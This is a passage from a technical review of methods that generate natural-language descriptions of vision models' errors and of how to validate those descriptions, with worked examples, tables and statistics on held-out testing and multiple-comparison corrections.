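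where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly, and Δ is higher for questions unlike earlier ones. The diversity term is necessary. Without it, the tested model failed on 67% of the valid questions, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many".

Their grouping resembles the tag-first methods for classifiers. A vision-language model lists the skills needed for every valid question, including those the tested model answered correctly. The program BERTopic clusters the skills, and a language model names each cluster. After the questioner was trained with the full reward, the smallest tested model failed on 48% of valid questions, up from 32% before that training. These questions covered 126 skills.

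Because the questioner tries to make everything hard, a skill's failure rate means little without the overall rate beside it.

| Valid questions answered wrongly | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skills | 48% | 45% | 29% |
| Sign recognition | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Fine-grained difference detection | 58% | 44% | 12% |

Sign recognition is 20 points worse than average for the 8B model but only about five points worse for the 7B model. The 8B model does unusually well at detecting small differences. It also belongs to a newer family, so its size may not explain the improvement.

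These rates come from the same questions that produced the skill names, so they are not a test on new items. Each question needs 3.3 skills on average, and a wrong answer counts against every skill the question needs. For example, a model asked to find the traffic light left of a train and south-west of a stop sign may recognise the sign but get the directions wrong.

Which answers count as errors is also somewhat uncertain. Human judgements agreed with the automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 75% of 1,200 answers. Jain, Yang and colleagues call this strong agreement, but with one answer in four in dispute, we can't conclude much from a difference of a few points between skills.

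### Using the descriptions to find more errors

Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) come closer to MultiMon's test in *VisionPsy-Nano*, where they use written descriptions of a model's weaknesses to produce the next questions. They were improving a vision-language model small enough to run on a phone. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acts as the teacher and maintains a catalogue of the smaller model's weaknesses.

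In each round, the teacher receives an image, a reference question with its answer, and the current catalogue. It writes new questions aimed at the listed weaknesses, and the small model answers them. The teacher grades the answers with access to the image, then clusters the recent failures and rewrites the catalogue. It can keep descriptions that still produce failures and replace the rest.

The researchers had started the catalogue with weaknesses from their own error analysis. The teacher rewrote all of these and added new categories, such as refusals and gibberish arithmetic. It also rated each cluster's severity and gave most of the new ones the maximum.

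The catalogue is not a survey of how common each weakness is, because the system looks harder where it has already found errors. If S is the set of image sources and r the running failure rate on a source, it samples that source in proportion to

0.35/|S| + 0.65r

If two sources had failure rates of 60% and 20%, about 65% of the images would come from the first. This is sensible for finding errors, but it makes them seem more common than they are.

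The teacher also writes the questions, grades the answers and names the clusters. If it misreads a certain kind of chart, it could mark correct answers as wrong and then report that the tested model is weak at reading charts. Hashmi and colleagues are more careful when they turn failures into training data, keeping the trusted answer to each original question and discarding generated items on which the teacher's repeated answers disagree. Training on the diagnosed weaknesses improved all four abilities more than training on the same amount of general data. This supports using the diagnosis to guide training, although the extra data could help even if some of the descriptions were inaccurate.

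*From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026) uses 12 fixed categories of image, such as medical images and statistical charts, rather than inventing its own. Each round, it tests a model on 200 items and reports the model's weaknesses within each category. If the items were spread evenly, each category would have about 17. A measured accuracy of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so a weakness could easily appear in one round and vanish in the next by chance.

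### Seeing and knowing

A name like "sign recognition" doesn't specify what went wrong. The model may have misread the sign, or it may have read it correctly but got its meaning wrong. Better images could help only with misreading.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by asking the model further questions. If the model gives the wrong native region for a moth in a photograph, they first ask whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, which is the correct species, and then ask the same about three wrong species. To pass, the model must answer yes to the right name and no to the others. Random answers would pass one time in 16. If the model passes, they repeat the original question with the moth's name included. A correct answer now suggests that the model had learned the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, while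 another wrong answer suggests that it hadn't learned the fact.

They applied this to four models and two sets of questions, one about plants and animals and the other about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Famous people and things |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly once it was named | 13–21% | 14–21% |
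| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even when it was named | 51–64% | 37–38% |

Missing knowledge was usually the largest group. But Vo and colleagues chose questions that require outside facts and removed any that a model could answer from a blank image, so the proportions don't apply to visual questions in general.

The sorting also stops at the first problem found. A model that can't recognise the moth may not know where it lives either, but the error counts only as a failure to recognise. A model might also pass the recognition check with only a rough idea of the species, because the wrong names are random members of the same broad group. Naming the species would then supply the missing visual detail, and a visual failure would look like a failure to retrieve a fact. Vo and colleagues treat the labels as results of particular tests, not as proof of the cause.

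They also tried matching the remedy to the predicted problem. GPT-5 repaired blurred images, identified unknown subjects, rewrote questions or supplied facts, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. In many cases most of the gain came from supplying facts, so the improvement partly reflects what GPT-5 knows. Using the model's internal vectors to predict whether a fact was missing or just hard to retrieve worked little better than chance.

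The shares of errors due to perception and to missing knowledge vary with the task. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) attributes 71% of a sample of GPT-4o's errors on scientific images of materials to missing knowledge and 27% to visual perception. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on mathematical problems with pictures to perception. The studies also used different models and error categories, so the subject alone doesn't explain the gap.

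One error can contain several kinds of mistake. In examples from *Lost in Perception* (2026), a model misidentifies part of a diagram, reasons incorrectly from that false premise, and gets the wrong number. A system that gives each error a single category, as *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) does for language models, would record only one of these mistakes.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests perception and reasoning separately, so an error can be attributed to either or both. One test asks the model about the contents of a diagram, and the other gives it the whole problem in words. If the model passes both tests but still fails the original problem, this suggests it has trouble combining perception and reasoning. After reinforcement learning, failures of this last kind made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

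The same approach would make a named cluster more useful. Suppose a system groups 100 wrong answers under the name "sign recognition", which fits both failures to read a sign and failures to interpret it. A developer could add the text of each sign to its question and ask again. If 55 answers became correct, the model had probably failed to read the signs in those cases, and sharper images might help. For the other 45, the developer would have to check whether the model knows what the signs mean and can reason about them.

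## How descriptions go wrong

A description usually passes through a captioner, a language model and a ranker, and each step can introduce its own kind of mistake, so finding out which step failed helps to fix a wrong description. Other mistakes come from the dataset, because its labels are wrong or certain attributes always appear together.

### "Cave" for a dark wardrobe

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on an ImageNet classifier's mistakes with these photographs, and the highest-scoring keyword for wardrobes was "cave". One photograph came from a Tanzanian household with an income of $32 a month. ClipCap captioned it "the cave is full of surprises", and the classifier labelled it a poncho. Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in poorer countries often stand in dark places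 that look like caves.

The keyword "cave" is a false description, but it does mark images that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier was right on 60.7% of the wardrobes overall and on none of those with "cave" in their ClipCap caption. A developer could use the keyword to search for similar failures, but photographing wardrobes in caves or adding caves to the training data would be a waste of time. Before attempting a fix, the developer has to look at the images and replace "cave" with something like "wardrobe in a dark room", which is a new hypothesis and needs its own test.

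A mistaken keyword can score higher than an accurate one. For stoves, Bias-to-Text found the keyword "fire", which is accurate because some of the households cook over an open fire. The classifier also got all of the "fire" images wrong, yet "fire" scored only 0.80, compared with 1.83 for the mistaken "cave". Ranking keywords with CLIP isn't an independent check, because ClipCap writes its captions from CLIP's image vectors. If CLIP represents a dark wardrobe as something like a cave, ClipCap may write "cave" and CLIP may then give it a high score.

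Artificial frost causes a similar problem. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added corruptions. The keywords for frost included "window", which Kim and colleagues suggest is because the frosted pictures look like scenes behind a window. Accuracy was 55.9% on the images captioned with "window" and 67.7% on frosted images overall, so the word has some predictive value. For artificial snow, the captions were split between "snow" (54.2% accuracy) and "rain" (51.6%), so one corruption appeared as two weaknesses.

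Misreadings are worst on specialised images. ClipCap described chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose", and aerial photographs with true but unhelpful ones such as "city from the air". Kim and colleagues conclude that such images need a specially trained captioner. The RadDiff experiments support this, since the system proposed a correct description for a much larger share of X-ray pairs when it had medical captions.

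For everyday photographs, looking at a dozen images is usually enough to show that a word like "cave" is wrong. Running a second captioner can also be an easy way to find doubtful words. When Kim and colleagues compared five captioners on portraits and birds, all five produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake". Words that only one captioner uses should be checked first, though they may be correct.

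### Describing the captions

A language model given only captions may describe the captions instead of the images. One pair in VisDiff's benchmark compares cascade-style bonsai trees, which hang down over the pot, with upright ones. VisDiff's top description was "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption".

Dunlap and colleagues had tried to prevent this by instructing GPT-4 not to talk about the captions, and they ended the prompt by asking for properties of the images, "not captions". They also banned the phrase "presence of", but GPT-4 still produced "presence of street signs", which was among the top three descriptions for the tobacco shops that only CLIP recognised.

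The ranker should have rejected the bonsai phrase, because no photograph can show a repeated word in its caption, but the phrase got an AUROC of 0.74. Its CLIP vector probably lies close to the one for "bonsai" alone. If the cascade trees match "bonsai" a little better than the upright ones do, the whole phrase will score well. Scoring "bonsai" by itself would test this. If its AUROC is also about 0.74, the other words add nothing to the score.

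Dunlap and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as language models get better at following instructions. One version of Truetsch and colleagues' system avoids this mistake by giving the model the images directly instead of captions.

### Too narrow or too broad

When VisDiff compared birds in the sky with airplanes in the sky, its top description of the birds was "images of seagulls in flight", with an AUROC of 0.99. "Birds in flight" scored lower, although it fits the whole set. "Futuristic motorcycle design" also scored 0.99, for a set of ordinary motorcycles compared with bicycles, and "woman driving vintage cars" scored 0.98 for vintage cars compared with modern ones.

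AUROC can give a high score to a phrase that is wrong for most of the images it describes, because it only considers which image in each pair fits the phrase better. Suppose one set has three photographs of birds, only one of them a gull, and the other has three photographs of airplanes. The phrase "a seagull" can still score well because even a sparrow is more like a seagull than an airplane is.

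| Photograph | Similarity to "birds in flight" | Similarity to "seagulls in flight" |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Eagle | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Distant sparrow | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Small plane over the sea | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Airliner | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Fighter jet | 0.18 | 0.14 |

With "seagulls in flight", every bird scores higher than every plane, so the AUROC is 1.0. With the correct phrase, "birds in flight", the small plane scores higher than the distant sparrow, so only eight of the nine bird-plane pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89.

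Scoring each photograph only by whether it fits the phrase would reverse the ranking. "Seagulls" fits one in three of the birds and none of the planes, so its AUROC would be 0.67, while "birds" would get 1.0. The problem therefore comes from computing AUROC on similarity scores, which give partial credit to photographs that almost fit the phrase.

Dunlap and colleagues blame outliers, meaning images with unusual similarity scores. This can only be part of the explanation, because AUROC ignores how extreme a score is. In a set of 100 images, moving one image from last place to first changes the AUROC by at most 0.01. That could reorder two phrases that both score about 0.99, but it can't make a bad phrase look good. Outliers matter more in small sets. The tobacco-shop comparison had at most 25 images in one set, so one image could shift the AUROC by 0.04 or more, which may help explain why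 "falcon images" came second.

Checking a description by counting matches requires both precision and recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical neural-network unit that responds only to pets. The correct label, "pet", scores perfectly on both measures, but "animal" also has perfect recall despite being too broad, and "dog" has perfect precision despite being too narrow. The paper proposes a missing-labels test and an extra-labels test to check whether a measure is reliable.

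A narrow phrase can be the right way to describe classifier errors. Konforti and colleagues point out that a group such as blond men can contain several smaller groups of failures, such as those on young men and men with rosy cheeks. They prefer small, uniform groups because these are easier to repair. This is reasonable if the classifier does worse on the smaller group than on other blond men. If it does equally badly on all blond men, the description "young blond men" will lead a developer to collect too narrow a set of new images.

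Descriptions can also be too broad. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino's phrases could be so generic that they didn't identify what was distinctive about a group. The groups had high error rates, but the top group from each tested method overlapped little with the five weakest groups in the reference list. A high error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right group or described it correctly.

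### Details that the captions leave out

In another benchmark pair, one set of cupcakes has buttercream, a soft whipped icing, and the other has fondant, a smooth sugar paste. VisDiff's top description was "cupcakes with coffee frosting", with an AUROC of 0.69. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the mistake to generic captions. If the captions mention only decorated cupcakes, the language model must guess the difference, and the ranker can only select the best guess.

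A low AUROC suggests, but doesn't prove, that the right phrase is missing from the list, because a real weakness can also have a low AUROC if it affects only some of the errors. It is better to check the suspected detail directly, for example by asking a vision-language model whether the icing on each cupcake looks smooth or whipped.

Longer captions did not solve the problem in VisDiff's tests. Dunlap and colleagues expect better results from prompts that tell the captioner what to look for. *GH-ESD* works this way. A language model first lists attributes that could matter for the task, and a vision-language model then describes one region of the image, focusing on one attribute.

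These directed captions were not very effective alone. On the *GH-ESD* benchmark, hypotheses derived from them had a Precision@10 of 0.21, compared with 0.62 for hypotheses that a language model wrote from general knowledge. Combining the two raised the score to 0.73, so the captions contributed some patterns that the general-knowledge hypotheses did not cover.

Descriptions also miss details when the relevant object is small. Truetsch and colleagues therefore crop the photograph to each road user and some of its surroundings, then draw a red box around the road user. *GH-ESD* likewise specifies which region the model should evaluate. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the top ten results were correct when the model evaluated individual faces, and six when it evaluated whole images. This is a single hypothesis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

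### Position and wording

Even a correct and detailed description can get a low score from CLIP. Dunlap and colleagues found that phrases such as "a plant to the left of the couch" often rank too low because CLIP is poor at judging position. They also found that small changes in wording can affect the score significantly.

Their benchmark doesn't measure the first problem, because it has no pairs that differ in position, size or image quality. Such pairs would have been hard to collect through web searches, since a search for a cat to the left of a dog, for example, often returns pictures with the cat on the right.

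Both problems are easy to test for. If "a plant to the right of the couch" gets nearly the same score as the original phrase, CLIP isn't responding to the position. Scoring several paraphrases shows how much a result depends on the wording.

Changing the scoring model can also change how a score is interpreted. Kim and colleagues scored the same keywords for blond faces with four models. They emphasise that the rankings were consistent, and in these examples they were, with "man" first and "actress" last for every model. But the score for "face" was −0.28 with CLIP and +1.46 with BLIP-2, so a rule that treats every positive score as a possible bias would include "face" with BLIP-2 and exclude it with CLIP.

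*GH-ESD* replaces the similarity score with a question. It shows a vision-language model an image region, asks whether the hypothesis fits, and uses the model's internal scores for the answers "yes" and "no":

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the score for "yes" is 2 and the score for "no" is 0, c is about 0.88. Unlike a plain yes-or-no answer, c also reflects how strongly the model favours one answer.

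The form of the question strongly affects precision. On a subset of the benchmark, this method reached an average precision of 0.47. Asking the model to write a number gave 0.23, and adding "not sure" as a third answer gave 0.18.

### When the label is wrong

Sometimes the description and the classifier are both right, and the dataset label is wrong. Kim and colleagues found the keyword "bee" for ImageNet images of bees labelled "fly", and "boar" for images of wild boars labelled "pig". A developer who read "bee" as a failure hypothesis would think that the classifier has trouble with flies that look like bees, when it had recognised the bees correctly.

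Other images have more than one reasonable label. The keyword "desk" came from photographs labelled "computer mouse" that also showed a desktop computer, and "market" came from photographs of custard apples on sale, which the classifier called a grocery store. These keywords are useful, but they describe a problem with allowing only one label per image.

A keyword can appear in captions for different reasons. "Bee" was also a keyword for ants, where accuracy was 12.9% on images with "bee" in the caption and 30.0% overall. Some of these images may really show bees, and others may show both insects. The captioner may also have mistaken ants for bees. This is plausible because the classifier tested here was itself a version of CLIP. If so, "bee" would repeat the classifier's mistake rather than describe what the images show.

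People can separate these cases by looking at the images without seeing the label or the prediction, but this is slow. For the *GH-ESD* benchmark, annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to failure patterns and correcting the outlines in the original data. The keywords don't reliably reduce this work, since attempts to find relevant labelling errors with them failed in the independent replication of Bias-to-Text.

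### Attributes that occur together

A description can be true, well worded and based on correct labels, and still name the wrong attribute. In Kim and colleagues' Waterbirds results, the keywords for misclassified landbirds include "ocean" (44.4% accuracy), "surfer" (55.6%), "boat" (64.7%) and "kite" (64.6%), compared with 89.9% for all landbirds. Surfers are usually in the ocean, so all four keywords could reflect one weakness on water backgrounds. The samples may also be tiny, since 44.4% and 55.6% match four and five correct answers out of nine.

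An invented example with 400 landbirds shows why more analysis of the same images may not help. Each cell gives the number of errors.

| | Surfer | No surfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 20 of 40 | No images |
| No ocean | No images | 36 of 360 |

The descriptions "landbirds by the ocean" and "landbirds near surfers" fit exactly the same 40 images. The error rate is 50% on these images and 10% on the rest. Any score based on which images a description truly fits will be the same for both. CLIP may still rank one above the other, but only because one word matches the pictures better.

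The developer needs images for the empty cells to tell whether the ocean or the surfers cause the errors. Suppose the developer adds 40 images of landbirds by an ocean without surfers and 40 of landbirds near surfers away from the ocean, such as in a car park. If the classifier gets 20 of the first group and four of the second wrong, the ocean is responsible. If the counts are reversed, the surfers are responsible. If it gets four wrong in each group, its error rate is high only when the ocean and surfers appear together.

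An error rate measured from only a few images in a cell is unreliable. If the true error rate is 10%, a cell with two images has a 19% chance of containing at least one error, which would make the measured rate at least 50%.

For composite images like those in Waterbirds, a researcher can create missing combinations of bird and background by pasting birds onto chosen backgrounds. With ordinary photographs, the researcher has to search for images with the missing combinations or edit existing ones. If the classifier is a concept bottleneck model, a developer can instead switch one concept at a time.

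Kim and colleagues use a simpler remedy when they retrain the classifier, treating several keywords as names for the same group, such as images with a water background. This avoids choosing between "ocean" and "boat", but a person has to recognise what the keywords have in common.

The comparison of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston shows the same pattern in real data. Five of the top eight descriptions relate to construction work in Singapore. "People wearing work vests" and "people in construction zones" have AUROCs within 0.006 of each other. A developer worried about a pedestrian detector would have to test it on workers in vests away from construction sites and on people without vests at construction sites.

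### How often descriptions fit

Few studies measure how often generated descriptions are false, too broad or too narrow, and benchmark averages can combine these cases into one number. VisDiff scored 61% on the hard pairs, but that score gives half marks to descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, so the share that was exactly right could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

Automatic judges are also least reliable on these borderline cases. Truetsch and colleagues compared their judge, the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, with a person on more than 1,000 descriptions. The two gave the same mark 80.3% of the time, and their marks differed by 0.104 on average. The average would have been about 0.099 if every disagreement had been by half a mark, so nearly all the disagreements were about whether a description deserved partial credit rather than full marks or none.

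The comparison between *GH-ESD* and HiBug2 comes closer to measuring an error rate. About a quarter of *GH-ESD*'s hypotheses and almost two-thirds of HiBug2's slices matched none of the expert-defined patterns. These unmatched descriptions are less likely than on most datasets to be real weaknesses that the experts overlooked, because the researchers replaced the models' predictions with correct answers for objects outside these patterns.

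The unmatched descriptions are therefore probably spurious or badly worded, but the judge only reported whether a description matched, so the figures don't separate these two problems. The researchers say HiBug2's tag combinations tend to be too general and leave out the specific context of the failure.

*GH-ESD* filters out spurious hypotheses by checking whether errors become more common as objects fit the hypothesis better. It sorts the objects by their matching score, fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. This test rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the error rate showed no consistent trend. Compared with an error-rate threshold, the test improved the combined measure of precision and recall by an average of 3.7%.

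Using the steepest window seems risky because a window may contain as few as five objects. If their scores run from 0.90 to 0.94 and the model happens to get the two highest-scoring objects wrong, the slope is 30. A version that uses rank correlation and requires statistical significance did about equally well (0.78 against 0.77) and is easier to defend. It also remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

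Newer language models don't seem to make much difference to hypothesis quality. *GH-ESD* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write hypotheses, and Precision@10 on the most strongly biased version of NICO++ was 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67. The model that matches hypotheses to images matters much more.

| Matching model | Precision@10 | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (similarity score) | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds |
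| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (question) | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4o (question) | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

SigLIP's time excludes the initial conversion of images to vectors. NICO++ tests contexts such as grass and dim lighting, so these results don't show whether asking questions also fixes CLIP's difficulty distinguishing left from right.

The evidence on newer captioners is weaker. With Qwen3-VL reading the images directly, Truetsch and colleagues' top description scored 84% on easy web pairs, 75% on medium pairs and 59% on hard ones. VisDiff's 2023 scores were almost the same, but they came from different pairs, so we can't measure progress by comparing them. Subtle differences are still difficult for the much newer model. A developer who wants fewer ill-fitting descriptions should probably improve the matching step before paying for a better language model.

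## Testing a description on images that did not suggest it

A phrase taken from a classifier's mistakes will almost always seem to fit those mistakes. Bias-to-Text takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images, so every keyword comes with at least one error. If a word appears in only one of those captions and in no others, accuracy on images with that word is zero, whatever the word means. Kim and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.0% for waterbirds with the keywords "area" and "great bird", compared with 75.6% for all waterbirds. One or two captions could easily produce such a figure. Even if the classifier got three out of three "great bird" images wrong, its true accuracy on such images could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

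A fair test needs held-out images, which played no part in suggesting or choosing the phrase.

### How the original images flatter a phrase

Choosing the best of many candidate descriptions inflates its score. Suppose a classifier's errors and successes don't differ in any way that words could describe, and VisDiff scores 30 unrelated phrases on 25 errors and 25 successes. Every phrase has a true AUROC of 0.5, but the measured value typically differs from that by about 0.08 by chance. The highest of the 30 will be about 0.67 on average. On 25 new errors and 25 new successes, the winning phrase would average 0.5.

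This inflation shrinks as the sets grow. The best of 30 useless phrases would average about 0.58 with 100 images per set and 0.52 with 1,600. A useless phrase is therefore most likely to score well by luck on a small error set, such as the errors in a single ImageNet class.

The score is inflated further because the proposer was shown some of the images used to compute it. VisDiff gives the proposer three samples of 20 images, which together cover about 49 of the 100 images in a typical benchmark set. CLIP then ranks the proposed phrases on all 100, so about half of the evidence for a phrase comes from images that may have suggested it.

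### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | Mistakes it can catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same images, same scorer | Phrases that fit errors and successes equally well | CLIP ranks VisDiff's candidates |
| Same images, independent instrument | Phrases that the scorer misreads | A person detector checks "people" |
| New images | Phrases that fit the first sample by luck | CLIP scores phrases on images from new prompts |
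| Images changed only in the named feature | Phrases for something that merely accompanies the cause | A generator adds a person to the scene |

A careful test uses both new images and an independent instrument, meaning a tool that was not used to propose or rank the phrase. New images alone are not enough, because if CLIP confuses dark wardrobes with caves, it will do so on new photographs too. A person detector won't make that mistake, but on the original photographs it can still confirm a pattern that arose by chance.

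### People, Instagram and picture frames

The person-detector check on VisDiff's description "people interacting with objects" was of the second kind. Dunlap and colleagues used the detector DETR and compared accuracy within classes that had about as many images with people as without.

| Model | With people | Without people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.7 points |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.6 points |
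| Ensemble | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.5 points |

The paper describes the decline as 3–4%, which matches the first two gaps after rounding. Choosing balanced classes was a good decision because it makes it less likely that people simply appear more often in hard classes. But the detector only finds people, not whether they are interacting with objects, so the check supports a broader phrase than the one VisDiff produced. The results also omit the number of images, which matters a great deal for gaps this small.

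Dunlap and colleagues also checked "photos taken from Instagram", VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2, against an independent source, the images' upload records. In these records, 72% of the ImageNetV2 images dated from 2012–2013 and 28% from 2013–2014, later than the images in ImageNet. The dates support their explanation that the photographs are newer, but not the phrase itself, since the records are from Flickr, a different photo-sharing site.

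The VisDiff comparison of two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, is a stronger check because it tests the descriptions on new images. VisDiff generated the descriptions from pictures made with 1,634 prompts in the PartiPrompts collection. CLIP then scored the descriptions again on pictures made with 10,000 prompts from another collection, DiffusionDB. The comparison covers differences between two models' pictures instead of a classifier's errors, but the same method would work for both.

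| More true of version 2 | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lively, colourful collages | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Vibrant colors | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sharply contrasting colours | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Shiny surfaces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Art displayed in frames or on stands | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The scores barely changed, as expected with 1,634 images per version. In sets that large, chance would raise the best score among 30 useless phrases by only about 0.02. The result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but CLIP produced both sets of scores, so any error in how it matches phrases to images would affect both.

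Dunlap and colleagues addressed that problem with two simple measurements. Version 2's pictures had higher average colour saturation than version 1's on both the original prompts (112.61 against 110.45) and the new ones (97.96 against 93.49), which is consistent with the description "vibrant colors". To check for frames, they used an edge detector to look for long, straight white lines in the pictures from the new prompts, and found them in 13.6% of version 2's pictures and 5.4% of version 1's.

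With 10,000 pictures from each model, that difference is far too large to be luck, but it is modest. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54, compared with CLIP's 0.66 for the phrase about stands and frames. The discrepancy may be partly because the edge detector misses dark frames. CLIP may also be responding to something else in the pictures. Either way, most of version 2's pictures are likely to have no white border.

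A high score on new images can also come from a whole list of phrases rather than any single one. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to describe the most and least memorable photographs in the LaMem collection. They took 25 descriptions of each kind, had CLIP match every photograph to the closest of the 50, and used the match to predict whether people would remember the photograph. The predictions were right for 89.8% of the test set. Most of the descriptions of memorable photographs concern people, close-ups or humour, while most of the descriptions of forgettable ones concern landscapes and cities. Distinguishing people from landscapes might be enough to get most of the photographs right, so the 89.8% is little evidence for a phrase such as "pop culture references".

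None of these checks changes only the named feature, but some images in VisDiff's benchmark could be used for one that does. They come from ImageNet*, a set of synthetic versions of ImageNet photographs that includes the categories "person and a" and "in the snow", as well as plain versions for comparison. Dunlap and colleagues used them only to test whether VisDiff could name the change. Running ResNet-50 on the plain versions and on those with an added person would test whether adding a person causes errors. The image generator may also make the main object smaller or move it behind the person, so someone should check a sample of the images first.

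New images of the same kind aren't always enough to test a description. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from language models. If every doctor in a dataset is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors can't be distinguished from one that responds to men. More data with the same overlap will fit both descriptions equally well.

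### What happens when a method tests hundreds of phrases

At VisDiff's significance level of 0.05, an average of 1.5 out of 30 useless candidates will pass. If the candidates are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes. Candidates are often near-synonyms. The average is then the same, but the false findings tend to occur together, and a developer may mistake several wordings of one chance result for separate evidence.

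The problem is larger for methods that search combinations of tags. Suppose a classifier is right on 71.2% of images, and a program measures its accuracy on slices of ten randomly chosen images. The classifier will get four or fewer right in 3.9% of these slices, so 1,000 slices will produce about 39 false alarms.

Chen and colleagues' 20-point rule for HiBug2 is looser than this. Here it covers any accuracy below 51.2%, so a slice with five of ten images classified correctly would also count as weak, and the number of false alarms would rise to about 130. With 40 images per slice, the same rule would produce only about four false alarms. The 1,086 weak slices that HiBug2 found for ResNet-18 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many slices it examined and how large they were.

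Testing flagged slices on new images removes most of the false alarms. Suppose there are 20 weak slices with a true accuracy of 35%, in addition to the 1,000 ordinary ones. The program flags any slice where the model gets four or fewer of ten images right, then tests each flagged slice on ten new images.

| | Ordinary slices | Genuinely weak slices |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 20 |
| Flagged on the first images | 39 | 15 |
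| Flagged again on new images | 1.5 | 11 |

False alarms make up 72% of the flagged slices after the first round and about 12% after the second. But the program loses nine of the 20 real weaknesses in the process, because ten images are too few to recognise them reliably.

A Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to account for many tests. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 30 phrases tested at the 5% level would each need a p-value below 0.0017. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. But applying it to all 1,020 slices would miss almost every weak slice, because only a slice with no correct answers out of ten could reach significance, and a weak slice has about a 1% chance of that.

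Combining the correction with a fresh sample works much better. Only 54 slices need testing after the first round, so the developer can collect 40 new images for each. At the corrected level of 0.05/54, a slice passes if the classifier gets at most 18 of the 40 images right. About 93% of genuinely weak slices would pass, and the chance of any false finding would stay below 5%.

A false-discovery correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the phrases that pass, instead of the chance of having any at all. The usual version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the kth of m values with

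(k/m) × q

where q is the share of false findings the user will accept. It finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and keeps the first k phrases. Here is an invented example with five phrases and q = 10%.

| Phrase | p-value | Bonferroni limit (5%) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
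| Fourth | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fifth | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Bonferroni keeps only the first phrase, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense for listing weaknesses to investigate. Bonferroni is safer when one false finding would have serious consequences, such as delaying a launch.

Neither correction makes it safe to test the phrases on the same images that suggested them. Both corrections need a count of the tests, which would have to include the phrases that a language model would have proposed if the captions had been slightly different, and nobody can count those.

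### How many images a three-point gap needs

A fresh sample also has to be large enough. To compare accuracy p₁ on images that fit the phrase with accuracy p₂ on images that don't, the number of images needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of images needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

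| Accuracy without and with the feature | Images per group, one phrase | Images per group, 30 phrases with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 67% | 3,800 | 7,600 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 710 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 180 |

Confirming a three-point gap therefore takes about 7,600 images in total, equal to the number in 152 classes of the ImageNet validation set. Even with unlimited comparison photographs without people, the developer would need about 1,900 photographs with people.

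By the same calculation, the 2.7-point gap for ResNet-50 would just reach significance with about 2,200 images in each group, and the 3.6-point gap for ResNet-101 with about 1,300. The agreement between the two networks adds less evidence than it seems to, because both were tested on the same images and tend to get the same ones wrong.

A test can need far fewer images if only the named feature is changed, because each image is compared with its own changed version. Suppose adding a person turns 6% of the answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by three points, and about 780 pairs of images would be enough to detect the drop.

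A small sample is usually enough to test for a large weakness. In the CelebA example, a few dozen new portraits would confirm the 48-point gap between blond faces in general and those with the keyword "man".

### How methods for text separate proposing from validating

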